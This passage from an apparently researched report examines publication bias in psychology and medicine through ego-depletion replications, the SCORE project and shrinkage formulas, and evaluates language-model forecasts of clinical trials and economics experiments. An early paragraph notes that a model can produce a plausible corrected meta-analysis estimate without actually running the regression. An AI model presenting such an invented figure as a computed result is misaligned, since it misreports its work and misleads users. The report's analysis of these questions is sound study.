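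However, the second request is underspecified. The corrections to the nudge data range from -0.01 to 0.31, and the predictor has to blend them if the prompt doesn't name a method. Naming the method, the set of studies and the kind of nudge would narrow the range. A recent date might also help, since some newer meta-analyses include a correction by default. For example, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* added a RoBMA analysis in response to the findings on nudges.

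Corrected meta-analyses may themselves be subject to publication bias, because a letter showing that a famous effect vanishes is easier to publish than one showing that it survives. Nobody has measured this bias, but if it is strong, a model could learn that correction makes effects disappear and apply that pattern where it doesn't hold. The clearest case is a pool of Registered Reports, which should need little or no correction, so an ordinary average would be the better estimate.

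A model can also write up a corrected meta-analysis without doing the correction, because it can produce a plausible intercept without fitting a line to any studies. In the invented example, a change of 0.08 in one study moved the right answer from 0.02 to 0.18. A user who has the individual estimates and standard errors would do better to run the regression in ordinary statistical software and use the model, if at all, to find the studies.

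## Ego depletion in replications and critical commentary

Ego depletion is a useful case for comparing corrections to meta-analyses, which infer missing results, with replications, which collect new ones. It is the claim that self-control draws on a limited supply, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. Psychologists have run more than 600 experiments on it, pooled them in meta-analyses, repeated them in multi-laboratory projects and debated all of this in print.

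In a typical experiment, one group does a task that needs self-control while the other does an easier version, and then both groups do a second self-control task. The effect size d measures how much worse the first group does on the second task.

### One effect in several genres

In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled 198 published tests of ego depletion, with 10,782 participants, and found an average d of 0.62. *How to Make Nothing Out of Something* (Cunningham and Baumeister, 2016) cited this result in defence of the effect. Roy Baumeister had led the team that proposed ego depletion in 1998.

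For *A series of meta-analytic tests of the depletion effect* (2015), Carter, Kofler and colleagues also looked for unpublished experiments. They found 620 experiments in total and kept the 116 that used the most common tasks. *Is Ego Depletion Real?* (Friese, Loschelder and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average effect fell to 0.43, and that correcting it for publication bias gave estimates from -0.27 to 0.24, depending on the method. Both extremes were statistically significant. A true effect of -0.27 would mean that exerting self-control improves it soon afterwards, so at least one method probably overcorrected.

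These doubts prompted Hagger to lead a replication by 23 laboratories, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), which found a d of 0.04. Hagger led both projects, so a change of researcher can't explain the fall from 0.62. *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* (Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016) pointed out that all but one of the laboratories had predicted a substantial effect, so they had not set out to debunk it.

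Two more multi-laboratory projects followed. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) used different tasks in 12 laboratories and found a small but significant effect, which rose from 0.10 to 0.16 after the researchers excluded participants who might have answered at random. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues recruited 36 laboratories for *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021).

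| Source | Data | Average effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 meta-analysis | 198 published tests, 10,782 people | 0.62 (0.57 to 0.67) |
| 2015 meta-analysis, uncorrected | 116 published and unpublished experiments | 0.43 (0.34 to 0.52) |
| 2015 meta-analysis, corrected | The same | -0.27 to 0.24, depending on method |
| 2016 replication | 23 laboratories, 2,141 people | 0.04 (-0.07 to 0.15) |
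| 2021 replication, 12 laboratories | 1,775 people | 0.10 |
| Vohs and colleagues | 36 laboratories, 2,461 people after exclusions | 0.06 (-0.02 to 0.14) |

The precision-weighted average of the three replications is roughly 0.07, about a ninth of the 2010 figure. Selection for significance could produce a gap this large. The tests in the 2010 meta-analysis had about 54 participants each, so an estimate had to exceed roughly 0.53 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.07 and journals published only significant results in the predicted direction, the published average would be about 0.64.

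But only about one test in 22 would give such a result by luck, so 198 published tests would imply more than 4,000 unpublished ones, which is hard to believe. P-hacking would reduce that number, because it produces significant results far more often than one time in 22. Friese and colleagues think selective publication and p-hacking almost certainly inflated the 2010 estimate. Writing before the two 2021 projects, they still called the evidence on whether any effect exists inconclusive.

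Vohs and colleagues unintentionally showed that blending the genres can produce a poor estimate. One of their analyses required them to say in advance how large the effect would be if it existed. They chose 0.30 as a compromise between the 2010 meta-analysis and the 2016 replication. Their data were 4.4 times more likely if there was no effect than if it was around that size. A predictor that gave the two genres equal weight would similarly write about 0.33, roughly five times what the replications found.

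### Whether the tasks depleted anyone

Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, another leading researcher on ego depletion, objected that the 2016 replication had used a poor task. Participants watched words on a screen and pressed a button for the letter "e", but only if it was not close to another vowel. In the classic version on paper, people first cross out every "e" until this becomes a habit, and then have to override the habit when the rule changes. Baumeister and Vohs argued that without the first stage, participants had no habit to override. They also pointed to participants' ratings of their own fatigue as a sign that the task had not depleted them.

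Baumeister had agreed to the protocol beforehand. In a reply quoted in Discover Magazine's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory*, he and Vohs said that discussions had stalled and that they had meant only "Sure, go ahead", not that the task was a definitive test. Hagger and Chatzisarantis answered that people under time pressure still have to suppress the urge to respond to every "e". They added that earlier published studies had reported depletion with letter tasks without the habit stage, and with tasks of similar length. If the task was too weak in 2016, those earlier positive results also need explaining.

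Vohs then helped to lead the test that she and Baumeister had promised. Experts on depletion proposed the tasks, and the participating laboratories rated how well each would work. Each laboratory used one of two procedures:

- Everyone crossed out every "e" on a page for seven minutes. One group then carried on in the same way, while the other had to follow a new rule about nearby vowels. Both groups then tried to trace figures, two of which were impossible, and the researchers recorded how long they persisted and how many attempts they made.
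- Everyone wrote about a recent trip for five minutes, but one group could not use the letters A or N. Both groups then answered questions that call for a careful estimate, such as how many seeds a watermelon contains.

The first procedure restored the missing habit stage. Both procedures made the first task harder, as intended, and participants in the depletion groups rated it as far more effortful (d = 1.64). The next table shows the two procedures separately.

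| Procedure | Difference in rated effort (d) | Depletion effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing out letters | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Writing without A or N | 3.09 | 0.01 |

If effort drains self-control, the writing task should have produced the larger effect, but it produced almost none. The comparison isn't decisive, because the outcome tasks also differed. Still, it is hard to argue that these participants didn't exert themselves.

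A defender of ego depletion could argue that the first task didn't tire participants enough, since fatigue differed much less between the groups (d = 0.24). In an exploratory analysis, Vohs and colleagues found a larger depletion effect among people who reported more fatigue. But participants rated their fatigue after the second task, so doing badly on it could have made them feel, or say they felt, more tired. The project also excluded 30% of participants under rules set in advance. Including them raises the effect to only 0.08, but makes it statistically significant.

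Englert and Bertrams (2021) argued in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* that the new test had not settled the question either. Hagger and Chatzisarantis themselves still believed in 2016 that ego depletion was real and resembled mental fatigue, and doubted only that short laboratory tasks could produce it. The replications are strong evidence about those tasks, but much weaker evidence about self-control after a twelve-hour shift.

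### How replicators choose their studies

Hagger's team replicated ego depletion because earlier analyses had cast doubt on it. Researchers who choose targets this way will find smaller effects than those in the literature as a whole, even if they publish every result. In the formula for genre, w_g is then flat, but p(θ | q, g) leans towards zero. To measure how much published effects shrink in general, researchers need to choose studies at random.

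In an early replication project, the Open Science Collaboration, a group led by the psychologist Brian Nosek, repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals and published the results in 2015. The reported success rate is either 36%, the share with a significant result, or 39%, the share that the replicators judged successful. Later projects repeated 18 experiments from two economics journals and 21 social science studies from *Nature* and *Science*.

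The largest recent project is SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, partly to see whether AI could predict which studies are trustworthy. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's replications of 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Of these papers, 49.3% replicated with a significant result in the original direction, as did 49.0% of those in psychology. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications. Low power can't explain the failures to replicate, since the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

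SCORE drew its papers at random, but teams chose which studies to replicate based on the money, skills and equipment they had. The organisers made 1,500 of the 3,900 papers eligible for replication, and teams started work on 198 and finished 164. Psychology's share grew from 24% of the papers to 35% of the completed replications, while education's fell from 11% to 8%. Expensive studies may replicate better or worse than cheap ones, and Tyner and colleagues don't claim to know which.

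The table compares SCORE with projects that chose their studies differently. The figures for the earlier projects come from *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* (Pawel and Held, 2020).

| Studies replicated | How researchers chose them | Replication effect as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Ego depletion | Earlier analyses had cast doubt on it | 0.11 |
| Psychology, economics and social science projects | Recent papers in a few prominent journals | About 0.5 |
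| Experimental philosophy | Papers on a list kept by Yale | 0.87 |
| SCORE, new data collected | Random draw, then feasibility | 0.39 |
| SCORE, existing data reused | Random draw, then feasibility | 0.77 |

SCORE sampled papers at random, and its overall ratio is still only 0.40, slightly below that of the earlier projects. Replicators' tendency to choose shaky findings therefore can't be the main reason that effects shrink. Ego depletion is a famous and extreme case, however, and a model may have read more about a few such failures than about SCORE's 164 papers. If it based its expectations on those failures, it would predict far too much shrinkage for most effects.

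The original effects in the last two rows should be reduced by different amounts. Some SCORE teams collected new data, and others tested the claim in existing data that the original researchers had not used. The success rates were similar, at 48% with new data and 51% with existing data. But the original correlations were 0.28 in the papers tested with new data and 0.13 in the others, and the replications found 0.11 and 0.10. Multiplying every original effect by 0.40 would match the replications in the first group but give about half of what they found in the second. A prompt for a replication should therefore describe the kind of data as well as the claim.

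SCORE covers only claims of a positive result, so it can't show how often published null results are false negatives. A model that learns from replications of this kind will get many examples of effects that shrink and very few of effects found where the original study reported none.

### Forecasting a replication from the original

Pawel and Held predict a replication's result with a formula that needs no knowledge of the subject. Let z be the original estimate divided by its standard error. Let h be the variance in true effects from one study to the next, divided by the square of that standard error. The predicted effect is the original estimate multiplied by

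s = 1 - (1 + h) / z²

or by zero if s is negative. The idea is that a barely significant result probably owes a good deal to luck, while a result far from zero owes less. With h = 0, an estimate two standard errors from zero keeps 75% of its size, and one five standard errors away keeps 96%. With h = 1, so that true effects vary as much as sampling error does, they keep 50% and 92%.

The formula also gives the chance that a replication will succeed. Suppose an original study only just reached significance and a second team repeats it with the same sample size. If the true effect equals the original estimate, the chance of a significant result in the same direction is 50%, because the new estimate is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. Shrinking the original estimate with h = 0 lowers that chance to 35%.

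Pawel and Held tested their forecasts on four replication projects. The forecasts performed well in two, and in the other two they were still much better than forecasts without shrinkage. But the formula corrects mainly for luck and only partly for publication bias. In SCORE, the original studies had a median correlation of 0.25 and a median sample of 206 people. For a study with both values, z is about 3.6 and the formula predicts a correlation of 0.23, or 0.21 with h = 1. The median correlation in the replications was 0.10.

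The formula corrects even less when a precise estimate comes from a biased pool of studies. The 2010 average for ego depletion is 24 standard errors from zero, so with h = 0 the predicted effect is still 0.62. The formula is meant for single studies, and this example shows that a small standard error doesn't protect an average from bias in how its studies were selected.

Anyone who prompts a model to write a replication should compare its estimates with this formula and with a flat multiplier of about 0.4. The format gives the model a fair chance of doing better, because a replication report usually states the original estimate, both sample sizes and the procedure before the new result. The formula uses all of these except the procedure. The prompt would be worth using only if it shrank the estimated effect for ego depletion much more than the estimate for a typical finding in experimental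 philosophy.

### Critical commentary

Comments, letters to the editor and retraction notices exist because someone objected to a study. Few people write to a journal to report that they checked a paper and found nothing wrong. Critical commentary therefore has its own selection bias, toward faults rather than significant results.

An invented example shows how this misleads a predictor. Suppose that 10% of studies have a serious flaw, that 20% of flawed studies attract a published critique, and that 4% of sound studies do. Among criticised studies, the share with a serious flaw is

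(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.04) = 0.36

Almost every critique claims to have found a problem, and a model asked to write a comment on a study will nearly always produce a confident objection. Yet 64% of the studies that receive a comment are sound. The proportion will be higher still for papers that nobody has criticised, because the model is then commenting at a user's request and not because someone noticed a problem.

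Conditioning on critiques of positive findings should therefore push estimates too low. But critiques of null results can push them up. Baumeister and Vohs criticised a null result, so the model could learn from their comment that the true effect is larger than 0.04. A prompt for "a critical comment on ego depletion" doesn't specify which kind of result the comment criticises.

How much to trust the genre depends on how often critiques turn out to be right. The ego depletion dispute offers a small test, since later evidence bears on several of its critiques:

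- Carter and colleagues argued that publication bias had inflated the 2010 average. All three multi-laboratory replications support them.
- Baumeister and Vohs blamed the 2016 result on the lack of a habit stage. Vohs's own project restored that stage and found little more.
- Cunningham and Baumeister called PET-PEESE, one of the corrections used in 2015, untested. The simulations that Evan Carter later led with other colleagues confirmed that it can fail badly, so this criticism was fair.
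- Cunningham and Baumeister also blamed inexperience, noting that ten graduate students had produced 32 of the 50 unpublished effects, with an average of 42 participants against 59 in published studies. Careless work might hide an effect. But small samples alone only make significant results rarer, and don't lower the average estimate.

Their best argument was that even among the unpublished effects, 75.5% were in the direction the theory predicts. If the true effect were 0.07, only about 60% of studies with 42 participants should find an effect in that direction. P-hacking in theses and conference papers could explain the difference, or the effect could be somewhat larger for some tasks than the replications suggest. The same article wrongly describes the letter task in the 2016 replication, which was meant to deplete people, as the outcome measure.

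Two of the four listed critiques held up well, one failed and one explains little. A single dispute isn't enough to estimate how often critiques are right, but it shows that skilled critics with detailed arguments can be wrong. In a prompt, the specific, checkable fault a critique identifies is more useful than its verdict. Asking the model for both the comment and the original researchers' reply would also make it less likely to favour one side.

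Retraction notices are a harder case because they withdraw an estimate without replacing it. A model conditioned on them has little basis for a new estimate, although it might learn which studies to ignore. Chauhan cites two tests suggesting that models often don't ignore retracted studies. In one, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 reports on the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers and never mentioned the retractions or other problems. In the other, three chatbots drew on 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles when answering questions. Asking a model specifically about retractions might help, but checking a retraction database would be safer.

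### The null result gap

Chauhan also uses ego depletion in a thought experiment. In 2026, someone asks an "AI scientist", a system that proposes, tests and writes up hypotheses, for ways to improve self-control. If the system retrieves only papers from before the replications, it will find a coherent, well-cited theory and build on it without inventing anything, even though the multi-laboratory results cast doubt on that theory.

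The measure Chauhan builds on such cases, the null result gap, is weaker. For psychology, it is the share of published hypotheses presented as successful (92%) minus the Open Science Collaboration's replication rate (36%). Chauhan gives no source for the 92% and introduces it with an "if", although it is close to other counts. The two percentages also have different bases, since the 92% covers all published hypotheses and the 36% covers findings that were nearly all positive to begin with. Using the same base for both changes the gap of 0.56 by only about 0.05 in either direction.

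A more serious problem is that a failed replication doesn't show that the hypothesis is false. Suppose every hypothesis is true but every published effect is twice its real size. A replication with 90% power to detect the published effect would have only about 37% power to detect the real one, so the replication rate would also be about 37% and the gap would be about 0.55. The gap would be nearly the same if about a third of effects were real at full size and the rest were zero.

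Halving every published estimate would be exactly right in the first case and wrong for every study in the second. We can tell the two cases apart using effect sizes from replications, but not using the gap.

SCORE allows a better-matched calculation. In a subsample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that 89.6% of the outcomes were significant. Subtracting their replication rate of 49.3% gives a gap of 0.40 for the social and behavioural sciences as a whole. This gap still depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, with success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, which would put the gap between 0.15 and 0.61. The highest rate comes from pooling each replication with its original, which reintroduces the original's bias.

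Chauhan goes on to argue that AI scientists amplify the gap at three stages: retrieving papers, writing about them and evaluating the result. The paper assigns each stage a multiplier and combines them as

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 2.18

Chauhan assumed these multipliers with related findings in mind and acknowledges that nobody measured them in a working system. The retrieval figure, for instance, draws partly on how much more often researchers publish strong results than null ones, which is a fact about journals, not search engines. The writing figure draws on Peters and Chin-Yee's work, which measured how broad conclusions were, not effect sizes.

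The paper also defines the index as the product of the three multipliers, 2.18, but then uses it for that product times the gap of 0.56, which is 1.22. More importantly, the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1. No stage can then reduce the bias, so the conclusion that the whole process doesn't reduce it follows from the definition. A search restricted to replications, or a prompt that worked as the remedy is meant to, would need a multiplier below 1.

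## Model forecasts of clinical trials from registry entries

A registry entry describes the planned trial, so forecasters can use it before there are results. Two projects from 2026 gave this text to language models and compared their forecasts with the real outcomes. The models forecast the size of the effect in one project and whether the treatment would succeed in the other.

### Hiding the drug

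*Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) started from 30,119 completed mid-stage and late-stage trials with results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Each usable trial supplied up to three contrasts, each calculated as the primary outcome in a treatment group minus the same outcome in a comparison group. An audit of the first version found that about a fifth of the group pairings were wrong, for instance because they compared two doses of one drug. After Koyun tightened the rules, 96 of 100 sampled pairings were valid. The final set has 9,996 contrasts from 7,207 trials.

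The main test uses 878 contrasts with yes-or-no outcomes, such as remission, from trials that posted results in 2023 or later. The model reads the protocol and predicts the risk difference. If 40% of treated patients and 25% of patients on placebo go into remission, the risk difference is 0.15. Accuracy is measured as

skill = 1 - (mean squared error of the forecasts) / (mean squared error of a reference)

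The ordinary reference gives every trial the same forecast, the average difference in the older trials. A skill of 0 means the model does no better than the reference, and a skill of 1 means it makes no errors.

A model can score well here without knowing anything about drugs, because it may have learned how patients with ulcerative colitis usually respond or what difference to expect against placebo. Koyun therefore ran a blind version of each prompt that withheld the treatments' names and descriptions. "Interventional skill" uses the same formula, with the blind forecasts as the reference.

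Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, had 57% less squared error than the baseline when the drug was shown and 46% less when it was hidden. That leaves 43% and 54% of the baseline's error, so the model's interventional skill is 1 - 0.43/0.54, or 0.20.

| Forecaster | Skill, drug hidden | Skill, drug shown | Interventional skill (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
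| Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.08 (-0.01 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |
| Simulator trained on the registry | 0.30 | 0.21 | -0.12 (-0.21 to -0.05) |

Sonnet 5's skill on interventional trials is 0.20, far below the maximum of about 0.82 that sampling error in the trials allows. Most of its accuracy doesn't depend on knowing the drug. Koyun puts that share at about two-thirds, but 46 points out of 57 is about 80%.

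Sonnet 5's forecasts do depend on the drug. Swapping the two groups reversed the sign of the forecast in 86% of the contrasts where the original forecast was not close to zero. Koyun also replaced each treatment with an unrelated drug, usually ezetimibe, which lowers cholesterol. In placebo-controlled trials, the average size of the forecast fell only from 0.19 to 0.11, although ezetimibe should do almost nothing for an infection, for example. The forecasts kept about 59% of their size, missing the criterion of less than half that Koyun had set in advance. Sonnet 5 may forecast a difference whatever the drug is. However, these prompts included group descriptions posted with the results, which can hint at the outcome.

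Sonnet 5 was also overconfident, since its 90% intervals contained the true result only 70% of the time. The width of the intervals was still somewhat informative. The average error was 0.04 for the quarter of contrasts with the narrowest intervals, compared with 0.10 overall.

### What a program learns from the registry alone

The simulator in the table is a much simpler program that learned from the wording and other details of 3,136 older contrasts. Showing it the drug made its forecasts worse. Much of that loss came from how it mixed text about the drug with text about the endpoint, and versions that didn't mix them scored between -0.05 and 0.00. Koyun also adjusted the blind forecasts using past trials of the same drug, but that didn't help either. Interventional skill was -0.04, with an interval from -0.17 to 0.05.

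Koyun suggests that the registry records what researchers tested but not what the drug does, and that language models probably get their information about drugs from pharmacology texts and published results. If so, a forecast prompted with a registry entry still depends on the journals, because the part of the forecast that distinguishes one drug from another comes largely from them. This is only a plausible reading, since a language model might learn more from the same entries than a simple program did from about 3,000 examples.

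### Clues in the blind prompt

Even when a drug's name is hidden, other details of the trial can suggest what it is. If a trial enrols patients with ulcerative colitis who have never taken a biologic (a drug made from living cells) and measures remission, the treatment is probably an advanced therapy of that kind. Koyun asked Haiku 4.5 to guess the treatment from the blind prompt. It named the right class of drug 45% of the time and the exact drug 21% of the time, compared with 2% and 1% by chance.

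The blind forecasts therefore draw on some knowledge of the treatment, and 0.20 is a lower bound on what that knowledge contributes. In an antidepressant trial, the protocol would usually reveal the drug's class, so interventional skill would mostly measure whether the model can tell one antidepressant from another. A genre prompt has to make that distinction to beat dividing every journal estimate by 1.32. The test set includes only 48 contrasts from neurology and psychiatry, on which Sonnet 5's interventional skill was 0.23, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.44.

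### Forecast or memory

Sonnet 5 may have been trained on the test trials' results, because its training data runs to January 2026 and none of the trials is recent enough to rule this out. Koyun therefore used Llama 3.1, whose knowledge cutoff is December 2023, and selected 217 contrasts from 152 trials that finished and first reported results after that date.

Llama's interventional skill was 0.01 on these contrasts, with an interval from -0.10 to 0.12, and 0.10 on the others. Memorisation would produce such a drop, but so could chance, since the interval for the difference runs from -0.24 to 0.06. Llama's skill over the whole test was only 0.08, which left little room for a drop. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many trials. With the prompts that included the posted group descriptions, Llama scored 0.09 on both sets of contrasts. This is slight evidence against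 memorisation, but hints in the descriptions could have kept the score up. None of these results shows whether Sonnet 5 had memorised anything.

### Forecasting results nobody has published

A forecasting contest can avoid the problem by using only trials whose results are not yet public. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CT Open*, describe a contest of this kind for randomised drug trials. It has three types of question:

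- Superiority: will the treatment group do significantly better than the comparison group on a given outcome?
- Comparative Effect: will the treatment group do significantly better, significantly worse, or neither?
- Endpoint: will the trial, or at least one group in it, meet a given endpoint?

The organisers set a cutoff date and screen out trials with earlier results:

1. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 search the web for any result published before the cutoff. A press release, a financial statement or a conference abstract is enough to exclude the trial.
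2. The same models look for results published after the cutoff, because each question needs an answer.
3. A conventional search engine and four medical databases provide another check for early results. GPT-5 reads each document they return and judges whether it reports results from that exact trial.

Researchers then searched by hand for information on 50 of the remaining trials, spending two to four hours on each. They cleared 49 and removed the other after finding a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

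Wang and colleagues released two sets of questions, Winter 2025 (314 trials, cutoff 31 January) and Summer 2025 (240 trials, cutoff 31 August). The first live contest accepted forecasts until 31 May 2026, and its leaderboard was due in early September.

The contest prevents models from recalling results, but it brings back part of the publication filter because it excludes trials whose sponsors don't report results and questions that the published results can't settle. Of the Summer answers, 60% were positive for Superiority and 75% for Endpoint. These shares could well be lower among all trials.

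### Simple models and similar trials

The table gives balanced accuracy on the Summer questions. This is the average of the percentage of positive answers a forecaster gets right and the percentage of negative ones. Always predicting success would score 50. "With similar trials" means the prompt included about 15 comparable completed trials and their results from the registry.

| Forecaster | Endpoint | Endpoint, with similar trials | Superiority | Superiority, with similar trials |
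|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 67 | | 73 | |
| Small neural network | 68 | | 68 | |
| Random forest | 66 | | 62 | |
| o3-mini | 59 | 59 | 72 | 73 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 56 | 74 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 74 |

The first three rows are standard statistical methods trained on thousands of older trials. They beat the language models on Endpoint questions, and logistic regression nearly matched the language models on Superiority. But on the Winter Superiority questions, the language models scored 68 to 71, while the best simple method scored 64. The Comparative Effect scores mean little, because 46 of the 49 Summer answers were "no significant difference" and balanced accuracy gives the other three half the weight.

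The language models in the table all date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Like *CT Open*, *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) provides evidence that registry text helps. It reports that simple text models using only ClinicalTrials.gov data beat random guessing. A version built on a language model did better than the simple models and beat the drug industry's usual benchmarks for neuroscience trials.

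Adding similar trials helped less than one might expect. Across both sets of questions, it produced statistically significant gains for these three language models in only two of 12 comparisons on Endpoint and Superiority. GPT-5 got slightly worse on the Summer Endpoint questions. Wang and colleagues examined cases where the added trials had misled a model and found that the trials were usually relevant, but the model did not account for an important difference. For a trial called MIRACLE, the open model Qwen2.5-14B found the comparable MARVEL trial but did not account for MIRACLE enrolling the subgroup that MARVEL had excluded. In early tests, adding animal and observational studies consistently made forecasts worse.

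Wang and colleagues also give Opus 4.5 as an example of memorisation. Its training data ends after the Winter cutoff, and its balanced accuracy on Endpoint questions fell from 80 in the Winter set to 58 in the Summer set. But GPT-5, which they don't flag as having the same problem, fell from 78 to 58, so the Summer questions may have been harder. The Winter score is also unreliable, since only 14 of its Endpoint answers were negative.

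### Whether models expect too much success

If language models inherit publication bias, they should forecast too many successes, and early evidence suggested that they do. *Can artificial intelligence predict clinical trial outcomes?* (2024) found that every language model it tested had trouble recognising trials with negative outcomes. HINT, an older neural network built to predict trial outcomes, recognised them better.

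The newer models in *CT Open* made the opposite mistake. The paper doesn't report which way the models erred, but this can be worked out from their scores. GPT-5's balanced accuracy on the Summer Superiority questions means that its accuracy on questions with positive answers and its accuracy on those with negative answers add up to about 147%. The paper also reports macro-F1, which depends on how the errors divide between false positives and false negatives. With 400 positive and 262 negative answers, only one division fits both scores. The same calculation for each model gives these approximate figures.

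| Model | Positive answers it got right | Negative answers it got right | Questions where it predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 85% | 59% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 90% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 96% | 32% |

The treatment succeeded in 60% of these questions. The older o3-mini was somewhat too optimistic, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were far too pessimistic. GPT-5 was also too pessimistic on the Winter Superiority questions, where it predicted success in about 37% of cases and the treatment succeeded in 64%. A prompt that only made GPT-5 more cautious would have made these forecasts worse.

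This doesn't prove that the newer models' forecasts are too pessimistic for trials in general. If the contest over-represents successes, forecasts that are well calibrated across all trials would seem too pessimistic here. A model could also estimate the effect exactly and still misestimate the trial's power, and therefore the chance of a significant result.

The direction of the bias also varies with the developer. *OptimismBench* (2026) asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, the probability that it would fail. Fourteen leaned towards success, and only Anthropic's frontier models leaned towards failure. Training after the prediction stage increased optimism in the Llama models and reduced the bias in the Qwen models. The study used general scenarios rather than clinical trials, but its results make it harder to attribute a model's optimism to bias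 learned from journals.

### Adding failed trials to the prompt

Lee has proposed two experiments that would address the question more directly. The first would take 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, show models only what researchers knew at the start of each trial, and ask for the probability of success. Lee expects the models to overestimate this probability for trials that failed.

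The second would use the same trials but vary the information added to the prompt:

| Condition | Added to the prompt |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing |
| B | Related trials that succeeded |
| C | Related trials that failed |
| D | Both |
| E | Both, with the cause of each failure |

The causes in condition E are a flawed method, a sound study that found no effect, and cases where nobody can tell which. Lee also plans to vary the number of failures from 10 to 200, and predicts that B will do worse than A, D better than C, and E best of all.

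Condition B recreates publication bias in the prompt, and condition C reverses it. A model that treats the added trials as typical should forecast too high under B and too low under C. Condition D would be a fair sample only if it included successes and failures in their real proportions, and the design doesn't specify the proportions.

The choice of measure is a bigger problem. Lee would score the conditions by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Lowering every forecast by the same amount doesn't change that ranking, so AUC can't detect whether a prompt corrects uniform overoptimism. The first experiment would also look at the probabilities given to failed trials, but even a perfectly calibrated model can give those trials high probabilities. If every trial has a 60% chance of success, for example, the model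 will give 60% to the ones that fail. Comparing the average forecast with the actual share of successes would avoid both problems.

Nobody seems to have published a run of either experiment. The test with similar trials in *CT Open* comes closest to condition D, but Wang and colleagues didn't separate the effect of past successes from that of past failures.

### Registry text as input

Both projects took the facts from the registry and used an ordinary instruction to request the forecast. Koyun told the model that it was simulating a trial and asked for an estimate with an interval. *CT Open* addressed the model as an expert and asked for probabilities. Neither project asked the model to write the results section of a registry entry, and neither gave it the same facts in the form of a journal article for comparison.

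The forecasts therefore measure how well a model uses a protocol. In the formula for genre, a detailed protocol narrows p(θ | q, g), the range of true effects to expect, and Sonnet 5's blind score suggests that this helps a good deal even without the drug's name. A registry-style prompt is supposed to change w_g, the filter on results, but neither project isolates that change. The posted results used for scoring are also incomplete, so even a perfect score would apply only to trials whose sponsors report.

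Koyun has released the contrasts and prompts, so the test of headings proposed earlier would be fairly easy to run on these trials. Researchers could ask for a registry results table in one prompt and a journal abstract in another. They would first have to record whether a higher number is good or bad for patients on each endpoint, because Koyun's contrasts don't distinguish a rise in remissions from a rise in deaths. Until then, averaging the errors can't show whether a model overrates treatments.

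## Model forecasts of social science experiments from preregistrations

Social scientists also register their experiments in advance, and several teams have asked language models to forecast the results. Unlike the clinical forecasts, some of these tests show directly whether a model overestimates effects. The most useful recent ones are a set of forecasts by the economist Eva Vivalt and a study in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered as the participants.

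### Early tests

In BrainBench, a 2024 benchmark from University College London, models and neuroscientists read two versions of a published abstract, one with altered results, and tried to pick the original. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*, the models chose correctly 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. A model with extra training on neuroscience reached 86%.

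BrainBench counts the published result as correct, so a model is marked wrong if it rejects a published effect that was a fluke. The score therefore can't show whether a model has corrected for publication bias, and a model that had fully absorbed the bias might even score higher.

Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, applied this design to 276 field experiments from leading economics journals. For each of 1,261 conclusions, a GPT model had to choose between the real conclusion, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. It was right 78% of the time. Chen and colleagues removed effect sizes from the conclusions, so the test covers only direction. A model could also raise its score by never choosing "no relationship", since journals publish few null results.

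Forecasting effect sizes is harder. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked models to forecast the effects in one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. But forecasts can correlate highly with the real effects and still be too large, because doubling every forecast would leave the correlation unchanged.

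### From registered plans to scored forecasts

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, scored models' forecasts of effect sizes, using results that became public after each model's training data ended. She started with experiments from the public registries of the American Economic Association and the Open Science Framework. They cover subjects such as AI tutoring, HIV medication, job seekers and nursing home admissions.

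She found 39 papers that first appeared in 2026 and had a detailed enough registration. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote forecasting questions from the registrations and analysis plans without seeing the papers, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. Each question specifies a treatment, an outcome, a population and a unit. Most of the questions were dropped before scoring.

| Stage | Questions left |
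|---|---|
| Written from the registered plans | 14,103 |
| Matched to a result in the paper | 5,307 |
| Result convertible to standard deviations (SD) | 3,171 |
| Result is a treatment effect | 3,068 |
| Close match, and not an interaction with a continuous variable | 1,459 |

The final 1,459 questions come from 36 papers. Astra could be tested only on papers released in May 2026 or later, which leaves 862 questions from 21 papers.

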